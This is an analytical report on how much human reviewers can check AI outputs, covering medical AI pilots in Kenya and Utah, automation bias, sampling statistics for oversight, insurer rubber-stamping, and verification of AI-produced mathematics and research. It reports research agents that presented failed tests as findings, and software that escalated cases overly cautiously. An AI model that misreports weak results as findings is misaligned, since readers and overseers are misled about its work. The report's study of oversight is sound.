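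Michigan Public (2026) reported that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, credits the tool with helping her find an infant's heart murmur that she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. If she had sent the child home, the consequences might have appeared months later, too late for a 14-day follow-up to detect. One case can't show how often this happens, but it is a reason to follow patients for longer.

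The trial also recorded how the officers responded to good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the AI had given a red warning. They judged its advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. The officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the officers' choice was unjustified in 72%.

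Emanuel and his coauthors could reasonably see this as experts ignoring a machine that is usually right. But the sample contains only red warnings, and a full warning may combine important advice with requests that make little difference to the patient. The very low rate of treatment failure in both groups suggests that many of the ignored warnings did no harm, at least within two weeks. Agweyu and colleagues did not test what would have happened if the AI had made the decisions itself.

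### Dividing the cases

When a person and an AI judge the same case, the person has to work out whether the AI is wrong this time, which is hard for someone less accurate than the AI. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that such a person could improve by always following the AI, which leaves little reason to have them decide. A hospital can avoid this problem by measuring whether people or the AI do better on each kind of case and assigning cases accordingly in advance, so nobody has to detect individual errors.

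Suppose a clinic has 800 routine cases and 200 unusual ones. The AI gets 98% of the routine cases right and 70% of the unusual ones. The physician gets 94% and 85%. The reviewer from the first table, who corrects 40% of errors and wrongly overrides 3% of right answers, could also check all the AI's answers. The table shows the number of correct decisions under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Routine (800) | Unusual (200) | Total (1,000) |
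|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 784 | 140 | 924 |
| Physician alone | 752 | 170 | 922 |
| Physician reviews every AI answer | 767 | 160 | 927 |
| AI decides routine cases, physician decides unusual ones | 784 | 170 | 954 |

A physician who reviews every case does barely better than the AI alone, because the physician corrects the AI's decision in some unusual cases but introduces errors in some routine ones. The reviewer also does worse on the unusual cases than a physician who decides without seeing the AI's answer, because the reviewer accepts many of the AI's mistakes. Leaving the routine cases to the AI and the unusual ones to the physician avoids both problems, and the physician sees 200 patients instead of 1,000.

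The gain depends on recognising the unusual cases. If the clinic identifies only half of them and leaves the others to the AI, the total falls to 939, which is still better than the other arrangements. If it identifies none, the result is the same as using the AI alone. A clinic can sort cases by the AI's own confidence, as in the urgent care study, or by features it can check independently, such as the patient's age or number of other illnesses.

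There is little direct evidence for dividing tasks between people and AI in advance. Only 3 of the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected did this. On average, these combinations did better than either people or AI alone (+0.22), but with so few experiments the true effect could be negative. MASAI is the best example from medicine, although it divides radiologists' attention among scans and still involves a person in every one.

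Combining human and AI judgements can also work when the two make different mistakes. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* describes a study in which combining the diagnoses of a clinician and a language model gave better results than either alone. *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions* describes a 2025 study in The Lancet Digital Health in which physicians' input improved AI models' diagnoses of complex cases.

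If a physician and an AI are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are unrelated, they are both wrong in only 1% of cases and disagree in 18%. A clinic could accept the answers they agree on and send the rest to a second physician. If the second physician settled 80% of the disagreements correctly, overall accuracy would be about 95%.

An AI's second opinion is useful only if it is independent of the physician's, and that independence is easily lost. When physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues gave their diagnoses before the AI responded, the AI's list, which was meant to be independent, contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases. When the AI went first, this happened in 3%. A clinic that wants an independent opinion from an AI should therefore not show it the physician's diagnoses before it answers.

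## How much a human reviewer can check: prescribing and other medical decisions

A physician who spends three minutes on each prescription renewal can review 160 in eight hours, if she takes no breaks. Reviewing 10,000 renewals a day would take about 63 physicians, and reviewing a tenth of them would take about six.

A pilot needs far less physician time than a full-scale service. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Doctronic, physicians approve every renewal for the first 250 patients. At three minutes per renewal and one drug per patient, that takes 12.5 hours. Reviewing the next 1,000 patients' renewals after the fact would take another 50 hours. Careful review costs little at this size, so the pilot can't show whether a company will still pay for it when the software has hundreds of thousands of patients.

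Sampling also saves less labour than the figure of six suggests, because physicians still have to decide the cases the software escalates. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Doctronic's software escalated 28% of requests in its first five months, for reasons such as complications or the need for new lab work. At that rate, 10,000 requests would produce 2,800 escalations and 7,200 renewals, and physicians would review a tenth of the renewals, or 720. At three minutes each, these 3,520 cases would need 22 physicians, including 17 or 18 for the escalations. Escalations probably take longer than three minutes, so the real number would be higher.

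A company that wants to save physicians' time therefore has a strong reason to make its software escalate less. Avoiding the 31% of escalations that Doctronic's reviewers thought overly cautious would save the work of about five physicians in this example, roughly as much as abolishing the sample would.

### Attention fails before time does

These figures hold only if the physician reviews the 160th case as carefully as the first. Experiments suggest that clinicians miss many of an AI's errors even in sessions much shorter than a working day.

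Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Patient Portal Messaging in Primary Care*, gave 20 primary care physicians a simulated inbox with AI-drafted replies to patients, which they could edit before sending. The researchers had put errors in four of the drafts, and only one physician dealt with all four. For each faulty draft, between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent it unedited.

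Training in AI may not be enough to stop physicians from following its wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from a version of ChatGPT. Half of the physicians received sound advice throughout, and they scored 85% on average. The others received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and they averaged 73%.

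Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

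In all three experiments the AI was wrong fairly often. A good system would make fewer errors, and reviewers are more likely to miss an error when errors are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added mammograms with known cancers to the ordinary workload of a screening clinic, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of those cancers, but they missed 12% when they read the same images in a test where half of the cases had cancer. AHRQ warns of a related problem, *vigilance decrement*, in which clinicians gradually pay less attention to a system that hardly ever fails. If software makes one serious mistake in 200 renewals, a physician who reviews 160 a day will see, on average, fewer than one a day.

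Clinicians don't accept everything a computer tells them, though. The Kenyan clinical officers ignored many warnings that experts thought were sound. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed earlier studies in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Clinicians may have learned from experience to dismiss alerts, because most turn out not to matter, and to approve recommendations from good software, because most turn out to be right. Both habits save time and are usually harmless, so just telling reviewers to concentrate is unlikely to change much.

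### Doctronic's first five months

The state published these results for the first five months of Doctronic's pilot:

| Decision | Result |
|---|---|
| Software recommended renewal | 72% of requests |
| First physician agreed with the renewal | 91% of those |
| First or second physician agreed with the renewal | 97% of those |
| Software escalated the request | 28% of requests |
| Physician thought a clinical escalation was appropriate | 69% of those |

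Doctronic's own physicians supplied these figures. Fierce Healthcare reports that when the first physician asked for more information, such as a lab result, the second usually thought the request was unnecessary.

The 97% figure is biased in the software's favor because second physicians reviewed only the cases in which the first had hesitated, so their opinions could raise the rate of agreement but not lower it. If they had also reviewed the renewals that the first physician approved, and had asked for more information in 9% of those, at least one physician would have hesitated over about 17% of all renewals. Doctronic could then have reported agreement by both physicians as 83%.

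The 91% figure is also less impressive when the software is compared with a program that renews every request. Across renewals and escalations combined, the first physician agreed with Doctronic's software on about 85% of requests. They would have agreed with the always-renew program on about 74%, only 11 points less, because physicians thought most requests deserved a renewal. These estimates are rough because they apply the 69% figure to every escalation.

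*Healthcare AI*, a set of State of Utah slides for the state's medical licensing board, makes a better comparison by reporting that reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. This is about as much agreement as anyone can expect where physicians differ among themselves. But two rushed physicians may also agree because neither noticed the problem.

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gave a broader account in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, saying that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had analysed the cases in which its software and physicians disagreed, and it rated none of them above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave found possible weaknesses, but the Office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary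 users unlikely. The Office had no robust evidence of benefits yet, though it had heard from users who liked getting an answer at any hour and in several languages.

Physicians were still approving every renewal in October 2026, so the pilot has produced no results from unsupervised renewals. In the next phase, the agreement requires physicians to review every renewal after it has gone out, although Fierce Healthcare described the review in that phase as a 10% sample.

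### The licensing board's protest

In a letter of 20 April signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only when the software was already in use. It argued that a clinician must reassess the patient for every refill, because someone who keeps renewing a drug without assessment may stay on an unsuitable treatment for months or years. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the pilot's overseers were five AI specialists, none of them a doctor.

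The state refused the next day. In its letter, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, 2026), the state said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the Board's role was advisory. Its main argument was that the pilot was already operating safely because a physician approved every renewal.

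That answers the Board's objection only for the first phase. The state promised that physicians would keep approving renewals in advance until the software demonstrated "consistent safety". But the agreement lists the measures for the first phase, such as how often the software and physicians agree, without setting a required score, so officials could decide after seeing the results whether they were good enough. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the Board in June to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence showed they were safe. The consumer group Public Citizen objected in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that such pilots make human review "episodic rather than continuous".

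The Board's standard is stricter than ordinary practice, because covering clinicians often approve renewals with only a brief look. Some patients also have no clinician to ask. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites an estimate that 22% of adults in Utah lack a primary care provider. Without a software renewal, they may run out of the drug.

Relations between the state and the Board have since improved. The state set up a joint working group with the Board and asked it to help evaluate about 40 proposals for new pilots. If a careful reader needed 20 hours for each proposal, reviewing them all would take 800 hours, so the people who decide how much review AI needs also have a lot to review themselves.

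### Nolla Health's acne prescriptions

Nolla Health consulted the Board before its pilot began on 5 October 2026, and a physician chosen by the Board oversees its reviews, according to HealthDay (2026). Nolla's software uses photographs of the patient's face and a medical questionnaire to choose a treatment. The main risks of the creams and gels it can prescribe are redness, dryness and peeling. The pilot excludes patients who are pregnant or have a weakened immune system, among others.

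Under Nolla's agreement, two physicians must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients, and review then shrinks in stages to a monthly sample of at least 10%. Unlike Doctronic's agreement, Nolla's sets minimum standards for the software's performance. Holland & Knight reports that to move to the next stage, the software must agree with the reviewing physicians at least 95% of the time and miss no "hard stop", a condition that rules out the drug or requires a physician's immediate attention. Nolla must also report harmful events to the state within 24 hours, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*.

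Nolla claims over 96% agreement with doctors in internal tests, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* quotes its chief medical adviser as saying that it tested more than 10,000 cases before the pilot. Both figures come from the company. Utah announced partnerships with outside evaluators on the day the pilot began, but the Utah Department of Commerce's *Commerce News & Announcements* lists no results in the following month.

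The cost of physician review gives Nolla a reason to want the later phases. The app costs about $5 a month. If a physician's time costs $150 an hour, a figure invented for illustration, two three-minute reviews cost $15, or three months of subscription. Having one physician review a tenth of prescriptions costs an average of 75 cents per prescription. At any realistic hourly rate, the subscription fee alone could not cover two reviews of each prescription, although Nolla may also earn money from custom-mixed medicines that cost patients about $50 a month.

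### What a clean record can show

Suppose physicians agree with 95 of Nolla's first 100 prescriptions. The agreement rate over many thousands of similar patients could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. This range is a 95% confidence interval, which means that ranges calculated this way include the true rate about 95 times in 100.

With so few patients, the pass mark is unreliable. Software with a true agreement rate of 93% would still reach 95 out of 100 about 29% of the time, and software with a true rate of 96%, close to what Nolla claims, would fall short about 21% of the time.

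The rule about hard stops is a weak test if few patients have one. If only five of the first 100 do, software that misses 20% of hard stops will still catch all five about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Nolla could test this better by giving the software several hundred prepared cases in which the patient is pregnant or otherwise ineligible.

Rare harms are even harder to rule out. If a serious event happened to 0.6% of patients, the chance of seeing none in 500 patients would be 0.994⁵⁰⁰, or about 5%. Seeing none in 500 is therefore compatible with a rate of up to about 0.6%, which would mean 6,000 serious events in a million patients. When no events are seen, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of patients, so it would be about 1.2% for the 250 patients in Doctronic's first phase.

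Monthly samples can also miss every harmful prescription. If 10 of 5,000 prescriptions are harmful and physicians review a random 10%, each harmful prescription has a 90% chance of being left out, and all ten are left out about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). With a 5% sample, the minimum under Doctronic's agreement, that rises to about 60%. To have a 95% chance of including at least one harmful prescription, a clinic would have to review about 26% of all prescriptions.

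Even then, the reviewer has to recognise the mistake. If reviewers notice 40% of the harmful prescriptions they read and check a 10% sample, they will find none of the ten about 66% of the time.

Samples are much better at measuring common problems than rare ones. If 10% of prescriptions have a flaw that reviewers can recognise, a sample of 500 will usually give an estimate within three percentage points of the true figure. Precision depends mainly on the number of cases reviewed rather than the share of all cases, so a very large service can learn a lot from a 1% sample about how often its software makes common mistakes.

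### Agreement with doctors and the health of patients

Reviewers could agree with the software in every case and still miss harm to patients. Doctronic's reviewers used the information the software had gathered to decide whether a renewal was appropriate. Suppose a woman who takes lisinopril has developed kidney disease and does not mention it. The software recommends a renewal, the physician reads the same answers and approves it, and the state counts the case as agreement. Adding more reviewers would not help if they read the same answers.

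Physicians may also agree with a recommendation because they saw it before making their own decisions. Doctronic could measure this by hiding the recommendation from some reviewers until they had decided. If, for example, agreement was 91% among physicians who saw it first and 80% among those who didn't, the 11-point difference would suggest that some physicians were deferring to the recommendation.

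Agreement between a physician and the software also measures the process of care rather than its outcome. When they disagree, both choices may be harmless. The American College of Physicians wants evaluators to ask whether the software misses important problems, wrongly approves or refuses refills, or does worse for underserved patients.

At the launch in January, the Utah Department of Commerce said the pilot was tracking safety, access, cost and whether patients took their drugs on time. Three months later, the Office said most outcome measures would come in later phases, once safety was better established. This sequence limits how many patients are exposed to an unproven system. But it also means that Utah would collect much of its evidence about patients' health only after physicians had stopped approving renewals in advance.

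Utah would also need a comparison group. Patients who choose an AI service may be younger or healthier than others, and the Office admits that it doesn't know how they differ. If serious harm followed 0.2% of ordinary renewals and the software doubled that to 0.4%, researchers would need about 11,700 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But Doctronic's first two phases cover 1,250 patients in total.

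### Review as a formality in insurance

American health insurers have already had doctors approve computer-generated decisions in bulk. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), ProPublica described software that checked whether the insurer Cigna covered each test or procedure for the patient's diagnosis. If it did not, a doctor could reject the claim as part of a batch, without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

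That comes to about 100 hours of work. At three minutes each, the claims would have taken 15,000 hours. Someone who saw only the signatures would have concluded that a doctor had reviewed every claim.

Cigna disputed this account. It said the software was a simple sorting tool for common, low-cost procedures, and that nobody went without care because of it, since the review took place after treatment. A denial could still leave a patient with an unexpected bill. Patients sued in California, and in March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to continue.

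The dispute over UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, concerns care that patients were still receiving. The insurer uses a program, nH Predict, to estimate how long an older patient will need a nursing home or rehabilitation after leaving hospital. STAT reported in *UnitedHealth Pushed Employees to Follow an Algorithm to Cut Off Medicare Patients' Rehab Care* (2023) that managers wanted staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. That target leaves a reviewer little room to disagree with the program. UnitedHealth says the program only guides staff and does not make coverage decisions.

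The families of two patients who had died sued in November 2023. They alleged that patients who appealed a denial won about 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 90% figure is little evidence of how many of the other denials were wrong.

In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the families' claims but let them argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contract. UnitedHealth had promised in its insurance documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The judge did not decide whether UnitedHealth had kept that promise, and the case moved to discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence.

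Doctronic has the opposite incentive in Utah, since it has more to gain from approving renewals than from refusing them. But in each case, the company that benefits from fast decisions also pays the reviewers. A regulator can check for rubber-stamping by asking how long each review took, how often each reviewer disagreed, and how many files they opened. Doctronic's monthly reports must include rates of agreement, and the agreement lets the Office request any other relevant information, so it could ask for review times too.

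### Getting more from the same reviewers

A clinic can choose which cases to review instead of drawing them at random. Suppose it can identify 1,000 riskier prescriptions among 5,000, such as those for blood thinners or for patients who take many drugs. It still has time for 500 reviews and spends 400 on the riskier group and 100 on the rest. The table shows how often the reviews would include none of the ten harmful prescriptions.

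| Harmful prescriptions in the riskier group | Random sample of 500 | 400 riskier and 100 others |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 35% | 3% |
| 2 of 10 | 35% | 29% |
| None | 35% | 78% |

Risk-based sampling is therefore far better than random sampling when the clinic knows roughly where the danger is, but much worse when the clinic is badly mistaken. Reviewing some cases at random as well gives the clinic a chance to discover the mistake. It has to analyse the two groups separately, because a sample full of risky cases would make the software's overall error rate look too high.

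Neither kind of sample shows whether the reviewers are paying attention. To test this, a clinic can plant cases with known errors among the real ones, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. Airport security uses similar tests, in which software projects pictures of weapons onto scans of real bags. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their true detection rate is probably between 67% and 89%. The clinic should also plant correct recommendations, to measure how often reviewers wrongly overrule the software. The break-even rule uses both rates.

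Planting errors also gives reviewers more mistakes to find, which may keep them more alert. Reviewing fifty planted prescriptions takes only two and a half hours at three minutes each. Making the errors realistic is the hard part. If they are crude, reviewers may learn to recognise them and relax the rest of the time. The clinic must also ensure that no planted prescription reaches a pharmacy.

Escalation rules can send a case to a physician before the patient gets the drug, whereas sampling checks cases only afterwards. In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed rules for some of the riskier drugs on Doctronic's list. For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel, the software would have to ask about unusual bruising, blood in the urine, new painkillers and planned operations, and refer the case to a physician if any answer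 was worrying. The first renewal would last only 30 days, and the patient would have to see a physician at about day 90 for a kidney check. For chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug that can disturb the body's salts, the patient would need a recent blood test.

The blood tests matter because they supply information that neither the software nor a reviewer would otherwise have. But escalation rules cover only the dangers someone anticipated, and every extra escalation takes a physician's time. Under Doctronic's agreement, patients can also ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists are told which renewals come from AI so that they can question them. These checks may catch problems that the rules miss, although pharmacists may be too busy to look.

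Tracking outcomes can reveal mistakes that the software and the physicians share. Nolla's patients have weekly check-ins, so it can find out within weeks whether a cream is working or irritating the skin. Outcomes are harder for Doctronic to track. It must report harmful ones "of which [it] becomes aware", but a patient who collapses at home may go to a hospital that has no contact with Doctronic. Regularly linking its records to hospital and pharmacy records would reveal more of these cases, though often too late to help the first patients affected.

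According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello warns that a system may change greatly after adoption without the scrutiny it received at the start. A clinic should therefore rerun its test with planted cases after every substantial update and review more prescriptions for a while.

Doctronic's physicians still approve every renewal, so Utah could plant faulty renewals among the cases they review before it reduces their role. If the physicians catch nearly all of them, their 91% agreement with the software becomes much stronger evidence that its decisions are right. If they miss half, physician review, the main safeguard in the first phase, is weaker than it seemed.

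## Science: who checks results that machines produce in bulk

A physician can review a prescription renewal in a few minutes, but a mathematician may need weeks to follow a new proof. However, a computer can check every step of a proof written in a suitable form, while no program can check a claim about an enzyme or a patient in the same way.

### The release of 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts on 372 problems, produced largely by an unreleased model. It withdrew three of them the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI's *Sharing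 AI progress in mathematics* puts the computing used for an average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

Suppose a referee needs 40 hours, an invented figure, to check one manuscript properly. Checking all 722 would take one person 28,880 hours, or about 16 years of full-time work. Producing results on all 372 problems took the equivalent of about 1,100 hours of computing, at three hours each, not counting failed attempts. Hiring more referees would only partly help, because few people know enough about any one of these problems.

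A *formal proof*, written so that a computer program can check every step, reduces this work. About 42% of the main results came with one, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If the same share of manuscripts had formal proofs, and a referee still spent four hours on each of those manuscripts, the total would fall to about 18,000 hours. The manuscripts without formal proofs would account for 93% of those hours.

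### What a proof checker verifies

OpenAI's formal proofs use Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The process has four steps:

1. Someone writes the theorem in Lean, using definitions from a shared library where possible.
2. A person or an AI system writes the proof in the same language.
3. Lean breaks the proof into elementary steps and checks that each follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms or from something already proved.
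4. If every step passes, Lean accepts the proof. The reader also has to make sure that the author added no extra axioms and left no gaps, which Lean permits in drafts if the author marks them.

Lean checks a proof the same way whether a careful professor or an unreliable AI model wrote it. The check can also be faster than human review. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to solve a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and 17 hours to formalise and verify the solution.

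People still have to check that the theorem means what its author intended. "Every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square" is true, because there are no such numbers, and Lean would accept a proof of it. An author who makes a similar mistake in a long definition can end up with a valid proof of an empty claim. On the public leaderboard that Lean runs for AI systems, a program checks the solutions, but new problems need careful review before they are added.

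A valid formal proof also doesn't show that the accompanying paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked for a Lean version, ChatGPT used the correct factorisation and Lean accepted the proof, although the written one was still wrong.

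Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five, so Lean has verified a weaker claim than the paper makes. They do not say that the paper is wrong, and Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. But a mathematician who wants to use the paper's stronger estimate in other work can't rely on the Lean code as verification of it.

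The three also argue that no computer program could translate mathematical prose faithfully in every case. Their result concerns the hardest cases, and an expert can still compare one paper with its code. For a long paper, though, the comparison could take much of the time that the formal proof was supposed to save.

Lean doesn't check whether a result is new, either. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrongly announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had found published solutions that the maintainer of the problem list had missed (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). Lean would have accepted correct formal versions of those solutions.

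### What mathematicians have found since

The three manuscripts failed because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 others, some to repair proofs or correct statements, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. More manuscripts may be vulnerable to errors in work they rely on. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of 38 groups of results from the release, found some that depend on other unverified manuscripts.

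Three withdrawals out of 722 is about 0.4%, which is a minimum because experts have not checked many of the others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, Infobae reported in late November. He also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worries most about proofs without a Lean version. The release includes claims about some of the best-known problems in mathematics, such as a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, but mathematicians had not confirmed these when OpenAI published them. The survey also lists several headline proofs that it did not check independently, including one on a case of the Hodge conjecture.

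AI reviewers may help find errors. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a tool, OSVerify, that found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions survived revision. OSVerify also found an error that broke the proof in another AI-assisted manuscript, after three reviews by ChatGPT and Codex had found nothing. These are selected cases from a paper presenting the tool, so they don't show how often it misses errors or raises false alarms. But the missed errors show that a clean report from an AI reviewer is much weaker evidence than Lean's acceptance of a formal proof.

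Some manuscripts are also too badly written to check. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, says a colleague tried to read a solution to one of his favourite problems and told her it would have gone "straight into the bin" if he had received it as a journal editor (Information Age, *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock*, 2026). Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, however, thought the papers he looked at cited other researchers better.

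OpenAI involved outside experts earlier when it announced three more results on 26 October. One was a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. Three specialists agreed to coordinate the checking, and two of them had helped to formulate the hypothesis in 1999, according to Inc. Russia. At their request, OpenAI published the proof and a Lean version immediately. In an open letter, the group asked how the profession should credit people who check and explain an AI's discoveries. Mathematicians build careers on proving theorems, and a year spent checking a machine's proof may earn them little credit.

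OpenAI has withheld another of the results, a 1,147-page proof about the Yang–Mills theory used in particle physics, while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. Withholding it protects other researchers from a possible false claim, but also stops anyone outside the committee from looking for mistakes.

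### Research without a proof checker

A valid proof stays valid however many other attempts failed, but the strength of an experimental result can depend on how many other experiments were run. If an AI system tests 100 useless drugs with a method that gives a false positive 5% of the time, about five will look effective. A reader who sees only those five results will be misled, even if every calculation is correct. To judge an empirical result, people therefore need to know what else the system tried and whether the data and the experiment suited the question.

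In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions from two unpublished papers to research on their own. Researchers had submitted both papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. For each question, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers on the conference's six-point scale.

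The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers still had to fix one software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Some of the agents' work impressed the original authors, but they rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1.

The agents' papers were rejected mainly because their conclusions did not follow from the evidence. The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, but tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. When the tests failed, they gave up the ideas and presented the failures as findings. In the data paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model and concluded that no such signal would work, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap". In the personas project, the agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach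 after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

AI reviewers also criticized the agents' work, raising many of the problems that the human experts later raised. But the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Kirgis and colleagues point out that they can't tell how good the AI reviewers were, since both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive.

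Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders, some of whom were coauthors of the study, knew that an AI had written the papers. A run with a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced similar failures, so the result probably isn't specific to Opus. Newer models may do better, and the researchers plan to test some. For now the study suggests that AI can do much of the labour in this kind of research, but that experts still have to judge whether the work answers the question.

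### The dispute over an enzyme system

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude model had found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 AI agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and picked out 20 for closer study. One agent noticed that one of these genes was near a gene for an unknown protein and short, repeating pieces of DNA. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic said its researchers' only contributions were the initial instructions and the laboratory work.

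Anyone with the database can check that the repeats are there, but finding out what they do takes experiments. Anthropic had not established their function when it made the announcement. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results interesting but said they didn't demonstrate gene editing, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

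Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same system for four years. He said that he found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified their associated RNA molecules more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports that the group had also used the experimental data that Anthropic said its AI had found independently. The group had not published its findings, but Mestre had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a manuscript about the enzymes to Claude.

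Mestre worries that Anthropic used this material to train later models, but there is no established evidence that it used Mestre's work. Anthropic denied it in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), saying that Claude was not trained on users' conversations, that the company's biologists had no access to them, and that the company knew of no earlier publication about the system. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic also acknowledged that earlier research had identified the enzyme, and claimed only the pattern of repeats beside it as new.

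If Mestre's account is accurate, Claude was not the first to find the system, even if it did so independently. Dated drafts could show what the Copenhagen group knew and when. Showing where Claude's idea came from is much harder. The agents' logs might show what they read during the search, but not whether something in the model's training had led them to the answer. Outsiders would need access to the training data to investigate that, so for now they have to rely on what the company tells them.

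Two mathematicians who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, made a similar complaint. They alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which the company denied. If researchers stop showing unfinished work to AI systems for this reason, they lose an easy way to find mistakes in it. Mestre is already winding down his projects with Claude and says he will switch to other models.

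### Peer review under load

Peer review, in which other researchers assess a paper before publication, was under strain before AI systems could write papers. Kirgis and colleagues describe exponential growth in submissions to AI conferences, which now use software to match papers with reviewers and often assign people who don't know the subject well. NeurIPS, one of these conferences, tells its reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but does not ask them to verify every line.

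In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review some of the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and the conference would have rejected about half of the papers it accepted if it had repeated the process. These two results are consistent. If each committee accepts 250 of 1,000 papers and only 125 are the same, each accepts 125 papers that the other rejects, so they disagree on 250 of the 1,000.

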